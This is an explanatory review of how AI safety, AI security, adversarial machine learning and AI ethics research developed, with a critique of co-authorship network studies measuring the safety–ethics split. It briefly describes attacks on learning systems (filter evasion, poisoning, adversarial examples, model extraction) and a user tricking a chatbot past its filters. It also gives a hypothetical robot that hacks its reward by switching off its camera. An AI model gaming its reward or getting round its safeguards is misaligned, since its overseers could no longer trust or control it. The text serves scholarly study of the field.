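# How research on AI safety, AI security and AI ethics separated, and where it reconnects

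## The four research communities and how they formed

AI safety, AI security, adversarial machine learning and AI ethics are four areas of research on how artificial intelligence can cause harm and how to prevent it. AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm through unintended behaviour, misuse or loss of control. AI security is research on protecting AI systems, their data and their users from attackers. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems (programs that derive their behaviour from examples) and defences against them. AI ethics is research on fairness, accountability and transparency, and on the harm AI does to people and groups.

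The areas overlap and share some researchers, but since the mid-2010s they have had partly separate authors, conferences and vocabularies. Researchers have measured the split between safety and ethics directly, by mapping who writes papers with whom. The evidence for a split between safety and security is mostly indirect. It comes from where people publish, how they define their terms and what they report about each other's work.

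### Adversarial machine learning

Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in cyber security, and *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) gives that as the reason attackers targeted them first. A simple statistical filter assigns each word a weight, positive if the word is typical of spam and negative if it is typical of ordinary mail. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the sum passes a threshold. A spammer can lower the sum by misspelling an incriminating word, so that "cheap" becomes "che4p" and the filter no longer recognises it, or by adding words that usually turn up in legitimate mail, and a person can still read the sales pitch. Both methods appear in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020).

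*Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, dates the first attempts of this kind to 2004–2006. Most were ad hoc tricks against spam filters and malware detectors, but in the same years researchers worked out the first systematic attacks on linear classifiers, the weighted-sum type just described. One early defence evened out the weights, so that no single word mattered much and the spammer had to change more words.

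Changing a message to get it past a spam filter is an evasion attack. An attacker can also tamper with the examples the filter learns from, which researchers call poisoning. SpamBayes, a filter that many early papers used as a target, gave every word a spam score and retrained on new mail. In 2011 Ling Huang and colleagues described an attack in which the spammer sends messages filled with words from a dictionary. Once the filter has trained on these messages as spam, it gives those words higher spam scores and starts marking the owner's legitimate mail as spam, which makes it useless.

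Research on evading classifiers moved from words to images in 2013. The usual way of evaluating a classifier assumes that future data will resemble past data. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), a 2013 conference paper that Biggio and colleagues later put online, starts from the observation that spam, malware and network intrusion break this assumption, because the people behind them adapt. It went beyond earlier evasion work, which had covered only linear classifiers and some close relatives. In the same year, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny, calculated change could make a neural network misclassify a picture it had classified correctly. They called the altered picture an adversarial example. In 2014, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy presented a way to produce such examples with little computation. They explained that the networks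 respond to their inputs in a nearly linear way, so many small changes to pixels that push in the same direction add up, as changes to words do in a spam filter.

Accounts differ on who started the field. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) traces the wide interest to Szegedy's paper but acknowledges that the work on spam came earlier. Biggio and Roli stress the continuity between the earlier and later work, and they credit their own group with the first adversarial examples against nonlinear classifiers, on images of handwritten digits. They have an obvious stake in the question, but the dates support their main point that computer security researchers had studied the problem for about a decade before deep learning researchers encountered it. Researchers in the field still publish at both security and machine learning conferences.

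In this community, a system fails when an attacker who stays within stated limits can make it err. A threat model sets those limits by stating what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and a result means little without one. *Security-First AI* (Tallam, 2025) sorts threat models by the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. A grey-box attacker knows some of this, perhaps the architecture but not the parameters. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs, as any customer of a commercial system can. Researchers use the white-box case as a stress test, and a defence that holds in one setting may not hold in another.

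### AI security

AI security covers more than misclassified inputs. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes its problems in the traditional terms of computer security: an asset, such as the model, its training data or the computers it runs on; an adversary who wants to steal, corrupt or disable it; and a vulnerability that lets them do so. The aim is to preserve the asset's confidentiality, integrity and availability. By this standard, a diagnostic system that leaks patients' records has failed even if all its diagnoses are correct.

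Researchers presented several of the field's best-known attacks at established security conferences in the mid-2010s. At the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in 2015, Matt Fredrikson, Somesh Jha and Thomas Ristenpart presented a way to reconstruct sensitive training data from a model's outputs. Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2016 how to copy a model by sending it queries and recording the answers. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017, Reza Shokri and colleagues showed how to tell whether a particular person's record had been in the training data. Each paper demonstrated a working attack, a kind of evidence that security reviewers have long accepted and that proves a flaw whatever the system's average performance.

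In *Building Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues (2024), who handle both kinds of problem at the software company Red Hat, say that AI security and AI safety call for different staff. They list the skills of AI security as cryptography, network security, access management and the handling of vulnerability reports. Safety, they think, also needs philosophy and cognitive science, which security teams have rarely had but the trust and privacy teams of social media companies often had. They add that a security hole exists from the day the product ships, while a safety hazard may appear years later because society's idea of harmful output has changed. This distinction seems too sharp for learned models, since a patch that closes one hole can open another, a cycle that Lin and colleagues describe. The point about skills is more convincing, and it gives one reason why people who work on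 the two subjects might seldom meet.

AI security is young as a named field. Tallam, who is affiliated with a security company and the University of California, Berkeley, complains that comparatively few studies treat it as its own research domain. She argues that it should come before all the others, because an attacker can undo any safety measure built on an insecure system.

### AI safety

For machine learning researchers, the founding document of AI safety is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in the summer of 2016 by Amodei, Olah and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poor design of real-world AI systems. It illustrates them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

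The designers may have given the robot the wrong goal. If it earns reward only for moving a box across the room, it will knock over a vase in its way (negative side effects). If it earns reward for seeing no mess, it may switch off its camera (reward hacking). The designers may also have the right goal but no way to check it often enough. The robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it cannot ask about every object, so it needs a way to act correctly with little guidance (scalable oversight). Other problems may come from learning itself. The robot should try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (safe exploration), and it should notice when habits it learned in an office are dangerous on a factory floor (robustness to distributional shift).

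Part of the paper's appeal was that these problems are harder than they look. The obvious way to prevent side effects, penalising the robot for every difference between the room's current and original states, would also make it resist all change, including changes that other people make. Comparing the room with how it would have looked had the robot done nothing works better, but this fails when the robot is carrying something heavy, because doing nothing would then mean dropping it.

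None of the five problems involves an attacker. Near the end of the paper, Amodei and colleagues gave a line each to neighbouring subjects, including privacy, fairness, security and the abuse of AI by criminals, and they expected fruitful overlap with all of them. They also wanted distance from discussions of superintelligent machines, which they thought could become needlessly speculative, so they chose problems that people could run experiments on straight away.

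Evidence that a system is safe is harder to define, because the claim is that something will not happen. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that safety researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent and put a bound on the worst case, whereas most AI research shows that a system has a skill and reports an average. By this standard, the 0.1% of cases that went wrong matter more than a score of 99.9%. Navaie proposes this as a norm for the field, and coded ten papers in a pilot study of current practice. Nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. With ten papers and one coder, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Even so, safety researchers appear to fall short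 of their own ideal of evidence.

*Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) reported that AI safety research had no independent conference at the time, only workshops and panels at the large general AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI. Much of its other work appeared in places that most academics did not read.

### How the safety community grew

Amodei and colleagues set their work apart from what they called the futurist community, groups such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that studied very advanced AI in a more philosophical way. This second root is older. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces alignment research, which tries to make AI act in accordance with human values, to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI around the turn of the century. Established academics took up the subject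 later, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who opened a centre for it at Berkeley in 2016. Most of their colleagues kept away. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently they had dismissed the subject as "very fringe". The two roots were never fully separate. A grant programme of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit focused on extreme risks, supported Paul Christiano, one of the six people who wrote *Concrete Problems*.

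In 2022, Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues began studying how the AI safety community grew. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They treat the community as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and examine four activities that support one another: career advice and web forums, the forecasting of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. They also describe a typical path through the community, in which hardly any step requires a university department. A computer science student joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading forum posts on how to make such models safer.

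Funding held the AI safety community together. Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the Future Fund of Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, which in 2022 paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community carried on, and other donors have put in a great deal more. Coefficient Giving, a foundation with roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the outlet's description of the field as an island is unlikely to reflect hostility. Much the same circle of donors pays for MATS and ARENA, programmes that train newcomers, and applications to MATS have grown about twentyfold in three years. *Math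 for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, still directs them to MATS and a similar mentoring programme for a first project. It lists four sources of funding: Coefficient Giving, two other private grantmakers and one government body, the UK's AI Security Institute.

In Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, a philosophy podcast interview, Ahmed says that recruits to AI safety had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with a few from philosophy and physics. The career site 80,000 Hours told them to choose causes that were important, tractable and neglected. As Ahmed recalls the pitch, everybody was working on ethics and nobody on the risk of extinction. If that is a fair summary, the people this advice brought into safety were also told that ethics already had enough people. The field's donors had similar priorities. *AI extreme risk mitigation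 philanthropic sector*, a book chapter about them, finds that they favour technical problems over social ones to an unusual degree.

Ahmed is a critic who doubts that the money is well spent and considers the feared scenarios speculative. The 2024 paper also defines its subject by ideas (effective altruism, concern for the far future and existential risk), so it does not show how many people who work on safety hold them. She describes most of the people she interviewed as very earnest, and some of them neither called themselves effective altruists nor shared the concern for the far future. The interviews with alignment researchers form a separate study, whose findings were still preliminary when Ahmed presented them in Santa Cruz in May 2025, according to the Science & Justice Research Center's *Shazeda Ahmed on Artificial Intelligence (Re)Invents Itself* (2025).

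"Outside universities" also needs a qualification. In a 2023 survey reported in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, 25% of 329 respondents named a university group among their four main influences, compared with 20% for 80,000 Hours and 11% for Yudkowsky's writing. So recruiting often happened on campus, even though the teaching, funding and publishing happened elsewhere.

These researchers published mostly on LessWrong, a web forum, and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum, where they could have quick, detailed discussions without waiting for referees. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, a very long time at the frontier of AI. Safety researchers outside academia gave other reasons when Krueger asked them in 2023 why they avoided the usual machine learning conferences.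 Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, and others said that they did not know how to write conference papers.

### AI ethics

Ethics researchers were building academic conferences in these same years. Workshops on fairness, accountability and transparency had run alongside machine learning meetings since 2014. In February 2018 they grew into a separate conference in New York, first called FAT* and later FAccT. That same month, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) first met in New Orleans, alongside the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Work on AI ethics began before these conferences. In the podcast interview, Ahmed points out that people had worked for years on biased hiring software, and on face recognition that led the police to arrest the wrong person, before any community called itself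 AI safety.

AI ethics studies harms that can occur even when a system works as intended and nobody attacks it. If a company trains a hiring program on the CVs of its past recruits, most of them white men from famous universities, the program may accurately do what the company ordered and still shut out everyone else. To show such harm, researchers compare how a system treats different groups, and they also draw on law, history and interviews with the people affected. At the first FAT* conference, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented an audit of commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. An average over all the faces would have hidden the difference. Navaie criticizes averages in safety research for much the same reason, but he is concerned with rare catastrophes,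 whereas Buolamwini and Gebru found an everyday error that affected particular people.

By 2018, ethics had two peer-reviewed conferences with published proceedings, while safety had workshops and forums. Conferences meant to join the communities came only in the 2020s, with SaTML for security and machine learning and IASEAI for safety and ethics.

### Intention as a border, and the problem of misuse

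Lin and colleagues propose separating AI safety from AI security by intent. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its resilience to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

They explain the difference between safety and security with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may corrupt the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text. Bob computes the number again, and if the two differ, he knows something went wrong. A checksum doesn't protect against an attacker, who can alter the text and compute a new checksum to match. To detect deliberate changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key only she and Bob hold. The same damage to the message therefore requires a different defense when someone causes it on purpose. This is the best argument for keeping the terms "safety"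 and "security" separate, and it explains why a safety researcher's tests may not impress a security researcher.

Misuse is hard to classify under this scheme. Amodei and colleagues had addressed the problem in a 2016 footnote. They treated a criminal's attempt to fool a face recognition system as a security matter, because it is an attack on a legitimate system, but called it abuse when a criminal trains a program to break into websites, because the AI is the weapon and nobody has attacked it. The second case fits neither of Lin and colleagues' definitions. It is not a safety failure, because the harm is intended, and it is not a security failure, because the program's confidentiality, integrity and availability are intact. Lin and colleagues count deliberate misuse under security elsewhere in their paper, but their definition of security does not cover it.

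Chatbots make safety and security even harder to separate. Lin and colleagues treat it as a security problem when a user tricks a chatbot past its filters to obtain malicious code, but they count avoiding "inherently harmful instructions" as safety. Under this division, if a chatbot writes malicious code for anyone who asks, its developers have a safety problem. If they train it to refuse and users find a way around the refusal, the developers now have a security problem, even though the harm is the same.

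The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which Yoshua Bengio led with support from the British government, avoids this by sorting according to harm. According to Lin and colleagues, the report counts malicious use as a safety matter, which would include the website-breaking program, and keeps "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. This makes safety a very large category. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the broadest version, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it simple and appealing, but at odds with how safety researchers and organisations think and talk. It would include nearly all of AI ethics. The narrower scheme of Lin and colleagues would include part of it, since they list unfair bias as a safety failure because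 nobody intends it. Ethics fits quite easily within these definitions of safety, which makes it more striking that the two fields have such separate authors.

This is a practical problem for measuring the separation, because every study must first decide which papers count as safety research. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), for example, draws part of its corpus (the set of papers a study collects and analyses) from the safety-related output of 35 labs and a number of individual authors. The labs range from the Center on Long-Term Risk to Meta, and they include the UK AI Security Institute, even though its name suggests security research.

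### What each kind of evidence can reveal

Researchers have four main ways of looking for a split, and each can miss something that another would catch. Co-authorship shows who works together, but it misses people who regularly read the other community's papers and never write with its members. Conferences and journals show whose reviewers and standards an author was willing to face. They are a poor guide to a community that publishes on forums, and a big general conference can host two groups that never attend each other's sessions. Citations show whose work an author knew of and thought worth mentioning, but a citation count does not distinguish acknowledgement, courtesy and criticism. Text analysis compares the words and topics of papers, so it can find two groups that are unknowingly working on the same problem. It can also overstate or understate the overlap, partly because one word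 may cover two problems. For example, "robustness" can mean coping with unfamiliar conditions or resisting a deliberate attack.

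## Who writes papers with whom

In a co-authorship network, researchers are points, and a line joins any two who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller (2025) built one for AI safety and AI ethics in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. The two computer scientists, at Carnegie Mellon and Emory universities, describe this as the first large-scale quantitative evidence of the split. Their numbers show a separation, but it looks milder than they make it sound, and their evidence that the links across it are fragile is weak.

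### Sorting 102,329 papers

Roytburg and Miller started with the 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four cover machine learning and AI in general (ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and AAAI), five cover language processing (ACL and related meetings), and three specialise in ethics or safety (AIES, FAccT and SaTML). The set does not include the 2025 proceedings of NeurIPS and ICML, which had not yet come out. They also excluded preprints, partly because preprints have not been peer reviewed and partly because many reappear as conference papers and would be counted twice.

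Most papers at these conferences have nothing to do with safety or ethics, so Roytburg and Miller filtered them twice. First, they kept every paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which they took from surveys of the two fields. The safety list includes "reward hacking" and "corrigibility" (an AI system's tendency not to resist correction), but also broad terms such as "interpretability" and "testing". The ethics list includes "algorithmic bias", "predictive policing", "data privacy", "hate speech" and "copyright".

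In a test set of 225 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled by hand, the keywords matched 90.7% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers. The keywords also wrongly matched many other papers, with false-positive rates of 41.3% for safety and 56% for ethics. About 11,800 papers passed this filter.

The second filter used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge from each title and abstract whether the paper was mainly about safety or ethics. It left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. To check the model, two people judged 120 of the same cases. They agreed with each other on 111; one agreed with the model on 109 and the other on 113. Roytburg and Miller report the agreement between the two people as a Cohen's kappa of 0.925, but 92.5% is the raw agreement, 111 out of 120. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance, so the real value must be lower, though the agreement is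 still good. The model rejected nearly half of the keyword matches from NeurIPS but only 11 of 613 from ICLR, although the two conferences publish similar work. None of the 120 test cases came from ICLR.

Each paper's label depends on its score, which is the number of safety keywords it matches divided by the total number of keywords it matches. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword, for example, scores 0.75. Papers that score 1 are "pure safety", those that score 0 are "pure ethics", and the rest are "mixed". The corpus holds 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

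These labels depend on vocabulary. A paper about why a model reached its decision is more likely to be labelled safety if its abstract uses the word "explainability", and ethics if it uses "transparency". People who write together usually share a vocabulary, so the method could find some separation even between two groups that work on the same problem. The language model also assigned a category to every paper it accepted, and those categories might have been better labels because they were based on what the paper was about.

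Authors get a score the same way, from all their papers together. For the author network, Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper in the corpus, because the network would otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. That left 4,564 people, or 22% of the authors.

### Correcting for chance

In the author network, 83.1% of links join members of the same group, a share known as homophily. Of the links that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% are to another safety researcher, and the equivalent share for ethics is 68.2%.

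Whether 83.1% is a lot depends on the sizes of the groups. If nine in ten link ends belonged to safety researchers, people who chose their co-authors by lottery would still produce a homophily of 82%. The standard correction comes from the physicist Mark Newman. Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, defines an assortativity coefficient:

r = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

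The coefficient is 0 when people mix at random and 1 when every link stays inside a group. Suppose, for illustration, that safety researchers hold 60% of all link ends and ethics researchers hold 40% (a person with ten co-authors holds ten link ends). Random mixing would then put 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 of links inside a group. With an observed homophily of 0.83, the coefficient would be (0.83 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.65. Because the 60:40 split is invented, 0.65 is not a result of the study. For comparison, Newman calculated a coefficient of 0.62 for heterosexual couples in San Francisco in 1992, grouped by race, and 0.59 for games between American college football teams, grouped by conference.

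Roytburg and Miller tested whether chance could explain the homophily by comparing their network with null models, which are randomised versions of it. The label shuffle keeps every collaboration in place but assigns the safety and ethics labels at random. The degree-preserving rewire keeps each person's number of links but changes whom they lead to. *Multiscale mixing patterns in networks* (2017) describes Newman's coefficient similarly, as a comparison with a randomly rewired network in which each group keeps its total number of link ends. Roytburg and Miller ran each null model 1,000 times, and the real homophily was higher than chance would plausibly produce (p well below 0.01 for both). However, they do not report how high homophily was in the random networks, so readers can't tell how large the effect is.

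Their other percentages allow an estimate of the coefficient. If every link is safety–safety, ethics–ethics or safety–ethics, then the figures of 73.5% and 68.2% imply that these kinds make up about 47%, 36% and 17% of links. The first two add up to 83.1%, which matches the reported homophily. Safety researchers would then hold about 55% of the link ends, and the coefficient would be about 0.66, which indicates strong sorting and is close to the invented example.

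Roytburg and Miller built a second network that links papers if they share an author. Homophily there is 71.2%, and fewer than half of the links that involve a safety paper (46.5%) lead to another safety paper. They call the effect "slightly less pronounced" than among authors, but the same back-calculation gives a coefficient of only about 0.40, which is a good deal lower. They attribute the difference to a few people who publish with both communities and so connect the two literatures. This suggests that teams are more separate than the subjects their members work on over time.

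### Half of the authors are "mixed"

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 count as pure safety, 1,003 as pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) as mixed. The high share of mixed authors seems at first to conflict with a homophily of 83.1%.

The arithmetic above leaves no room for a separate class of links to mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller count only safety–safety and ethics–ethics links as homophilous, so the three percentages are consistent only if the calculation either ignored every link to a mixed author or assigned each mixed author to the nearer side. If it ignored those links, the 83.1% describes collaborations among a minority of the network. If it assigned mixed authors to a side, Roytburg and Miller are wrong to say that these collaborations join people "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics". The second explanation seems likelier, because homophily changes noticeably when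 they remove the best-connected authors. Most of those authors have probably written enough papers to count as mixed, and removing them would have had little effect if their links had never been in the calculation.

One ethics keyword in one abstract is enough to make an author with a dozen safety papers count as mixed. About 9% of authors with a single paper are mixed, roughly the share of mixed papers in the corpus. If mixed papers turned up at the average rate, someone who stayed in one field for ten papers would still have about a 63% chance of writing at least one.

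If everyone drew their papers from the corpus at random, about 59% of people with two papers would be mixed authors, as would 81% of people with three. The real figure is lower, at 51% of everyone with two or more papers, so researchers do specialise. The large mixed group is compatible with a real separation, but it is too large to fit two entirely separate groups of researchers. The "mixed" label is also too coarse to show how many people seriously work on both subjects.

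A better method would have been Newman's second version of the coefficient, which is for characteristics that come in degrees, such as age, and correlates the values at the two ends of each link. (For the ages of American married couples, it is 0.57.) Roytburg and Miller's author scores already run from 0 to 1. Using them directly would have counted someone who had written a dozen safety papers and one ethics paper as mostly a safety researcher, and nobody would have had to decide which group mixed authors belong to.

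### How far apart the communities are

Mathematicians have long measured their distance from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian who published at least 1,401 papers. People who wrote with Erdős have an Erdős number of 1, people who wrote with one of those co-authors but not with Erdős have a 2, and so on. The average is about 4.7, according to Newman's *Who is the best connected scientist?* The shortest path between any two researchers is the one with the fewest co-authorship steps, or hops. Some pairs have no path between them. In networks Newman built from papers of the late 1990s, 93% of biomedical authors belonged to a single connected group, but only 57% of computer scientists did.

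Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by five or fewer co-authorship links. Of the pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher, 16.9% were connected this way, compared with 21.5% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled. They conclude that something obstructs the path between the two communities.

An appendix to the December 2025 version of the paper gives figures for pairs within each community, which complicate the conclusion. Of pairs of safety researchers, 23.6% are within five hops of each other, compared with only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers. A safety researcher and an ethics researcher are therefore slightly more likely to be that close than two ethics researchers are. Roytburg and Miller compare the cross-community figure with the average of the two communities, 19.3%, which doesn't show how loosely ethics researchers are connected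 to each other.

The separation is clearest at short distances in the co-authorship network. Within three hops, 4.1% of pairs of safety researchers and 2.3% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected, compared with 1.8% of cross-community pairs. Within seven hops, the cross-community figure is 33.8%, one percentage point below the average within the two communities, and the difference is no longer statistically significant. One would expect this pattern if people choose most of their direct co-authors from their own community but both communities belong to the same larger network.

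The 21.5% baseline is probably also too high. Shuffling labels does not change who is connected to whom, so the expected figure is the average over all pairs of people whose labels are shuffled. For the 1,233 pure safety and 1,003 pure ethics authors, that average is about 18.6%. The higher baseline suggests that the shuffle also included mixed authors, who tend to have more papers and therefore more connections. Compared with 18.6%, the shortfall in cross-community contact is 1.7 percentage points instead of 4.6.

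Roytburg and Miller also calculated a weighted distance, in which two people who have written many papers together count as closer than two who have written only one. Pairs from different communities are again further apart, although the researchers call the average path lengths "superficially similar".

### Are the bridges fragile?

Roytburg and Miller measure how much the connections between safety and ethics researchers depend on a few people. They use bridge concentration, the share of shortest paths between the two groups that pass through a chosen set of well-connected authors. The top 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of these paths, and the top 5%, about 228 people, lie on 88.1%. Roytburg and Miller infer that exchange between the communities is "critically dependent on a few central individuals".

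When the labels are shuffled, which splits the same researchers into two groups at random, the top 1% (about 46 people) still lie on 52.9% of the shortest paths between the groups. Only about five percentage points of the 58.0% therefore have anything to do with safety and ethics. In the rewired network the figure is 38.3%, so the real network is more concentrated than the number of links per person would require. This is probably because researchers work in close teams with few links to other teams, and it affects contact between any two parts of the network.

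This kind of concentration is normal in science. Newman found that, on average, 64% of a scientist's shortest paths to other scientists run through a single collaborator.

The abstract contains a related error. It attributes more than 85% of all bridging connections to "just 5% of papers", but the only matching figure in the results, 88.1%, is for the top 5% of authors. The error appears in the December 2025 version and remains in the record of Roytburg and Miller's published paper, dated July 2026. The difference matters because 5% of the papers would be some 320 documents, while 5% of the authors is a group of people who could retire or change fields. Even with shuffled labels, the top 5% of authors lie on 86.4% of the paths, so "more than 85%" would also be true of two groups chosen at random.

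To test how fragile the connection is, Roytburg and Miller removed the best-connected authors from the network, up to 200 of them, and measured bridge concentration again. After they had removed 100, the share of paths through the top 1% was 0.0%. They describe a collapse that "far outpaces the decay in our null models". Their own table contradicts this. In both null models, the share for the top 1% also falls to 0.0% once 100 authors are gone. The figures for the top 5% are more informative:

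| Authors removed | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The real network loses 37 percentage points, slightly less than the network with shuffled labels (39) and much less than the rewired network (59).

The zeros probably appear because the top 1% is a group of about 46 people, and removing the 100 best-connected authors very likely removes all of them. People who are no longer in the network cannot lie on any path. If Roytburg and Miller had ranked the remaining authors again, some paths would have run through the new top 1%.

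Bridge concentration is also the wrong measure of fragility, because it can fall while the two communities stay in contact through other people. A better test would count how many safety and ethics researchers can still reach each other after the removals, and measure how much longer their paths have become. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, a well-known study in physics, took this approach. In networks where a few points have very many links and most have few, removing the best-connected 5% doubled the diameter, a measure of how far apart the points are. Such networks are generally vulnerable to losing their best-connected points, so even a good result from this test would need to be compared with contact inside each community.

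The best evidence for Roytburg and Miller's view is how homophily, the share of links that stay within one community, changes when they remove the best-connected authors from the network. It rises from 83.1% to 89.7% after 200 removals and to 90.7% after 400, which is nearly 9% of the network. The share of links that cross between the communities therefore falls from about 17% to about 9%. This suggests that the best-connected researchers collaborate across the border more than others do, and that the two communities would have fewer direct ties without them.

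Roytburg and Miller write of a "growing schism", but they pool all six years into one network, so their results cannot show whether the gap has widened. Neither null model accounts for where people work or which conferences they attend, either. A third of the corpus comes from language-processing conferences, whose researchers have their own colleagues and topics, such as hate speech. Some of the apparent split between safety and ethics could therefore arise because language researchers and machine-learning researchers tend to work within their own fields. Shuffling the labels only among authors at the same conference would show how much of the split this explains.

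### Co-authorship within AI safety

Anna Thieser and a fellow doctoral student in social science at Columbia University have mapped collaboration between universities, companies and nonprofits within AI safety. They hand-picked a small corpus of works that practitioners regard as the canon, with 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. They started from landmark papers, followed the field's forums and prominent researchers, and compared the result with four reading lists, including a Harvard syllabus and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. The corpus includes *Concrete Problems*, which is too old to be in Roytburg and Miller's.

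Each paper adds a link between every pair of its authors. To stop papers with dozens of authors from dominating the network, the students gave each link a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors on the paper. Each link therefore has a weight of 1 on a two-author paper and 0.25 on a 17-author paper.

More than 95% of the authors belong to one connected network, but academic and company researchers form distinct clusters within it. Researchers who have worked in more than one place often connect these clusters. Authors with several affiliations make up less than 10% of the network but over 60% of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how many of the shortest paths between other authors run through a person. Most of them changed jobs in mid-career rather than going into industry as students after a few academic papers. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a conference abstract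 that appears to describe the same project, concludes that researchers with such hybrid credentials "stitch together academic and for-profit institutional worlds".

The method partly produces that result. An author with only one paper in the corpus has no betweenness, because their co-authors are all linked to one another through that paper. Such an author also has little chance to show a second affiliation. People with several papers are therefore likely to score higher on both measures, so the two will correlate to some extent whether or not changing jobs creates bridges. Comparing people who moved with people who published equally often but stayed would separate the effect of moving from that of publishing more.

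The students drew a second network, showing which institutions write papers together. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but elite universities are the most central, and the three companies rank much lower, probably because their researchers write mainly with their own colleagues. According to Transformer, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish around 2022, and a former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for anything unflattering. Such reviews would make joint papers with outsiders harder to arrange, although the co-authorship data cannot show that they are the cause.

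Researchers at universities, companies and nonprofits write with each other almost as often as chance would predict (the assortativity coefficient is 0.087). The coefficient for safety and ethics is much higher, at roughly 0.66. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because they come from different kinds of network and different groupings, but the sector a safety researcher works in seems to be much less of a barrier than the line between safety and ethics. Job advertisements also suggest that employers value people who can move between sectors. Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025) describes a study by Thieser and the sociologist Gil Eyal of 168 postings from the 80,000 Hours site, in which employers looked for candidates who combined academic rigour with industry innovation.

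The central place of universities may be exaggerated. Mentors at MATS and similar programmes come from universities and companies, and trainees may give the university where they are enrolled as their affiliation. MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole corpus contains, and a selection that included all such work could look quite different. Thieser accepts that "every purposive sample is opinionated" and has asked other researchers what is missing. She and her colleague also want a comparison with another field that has strong ties to industry. Without one, it is hard to know whether AI safety depends on people who change jobs more than the rest of computer science does.

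### The missing security conferences

Neither study searched the proceedings of the main ACM, USENIX and IEEE security conferences. The closest of Roytburg and Miller's twelve venues was SaTML, which supplied 112 of their 6,442 papers. Thieser and her colleague relied on safety researchers' own forums and reading lists, so a security paper was unlikely to enter their corpus unless safety researchers already knew it.

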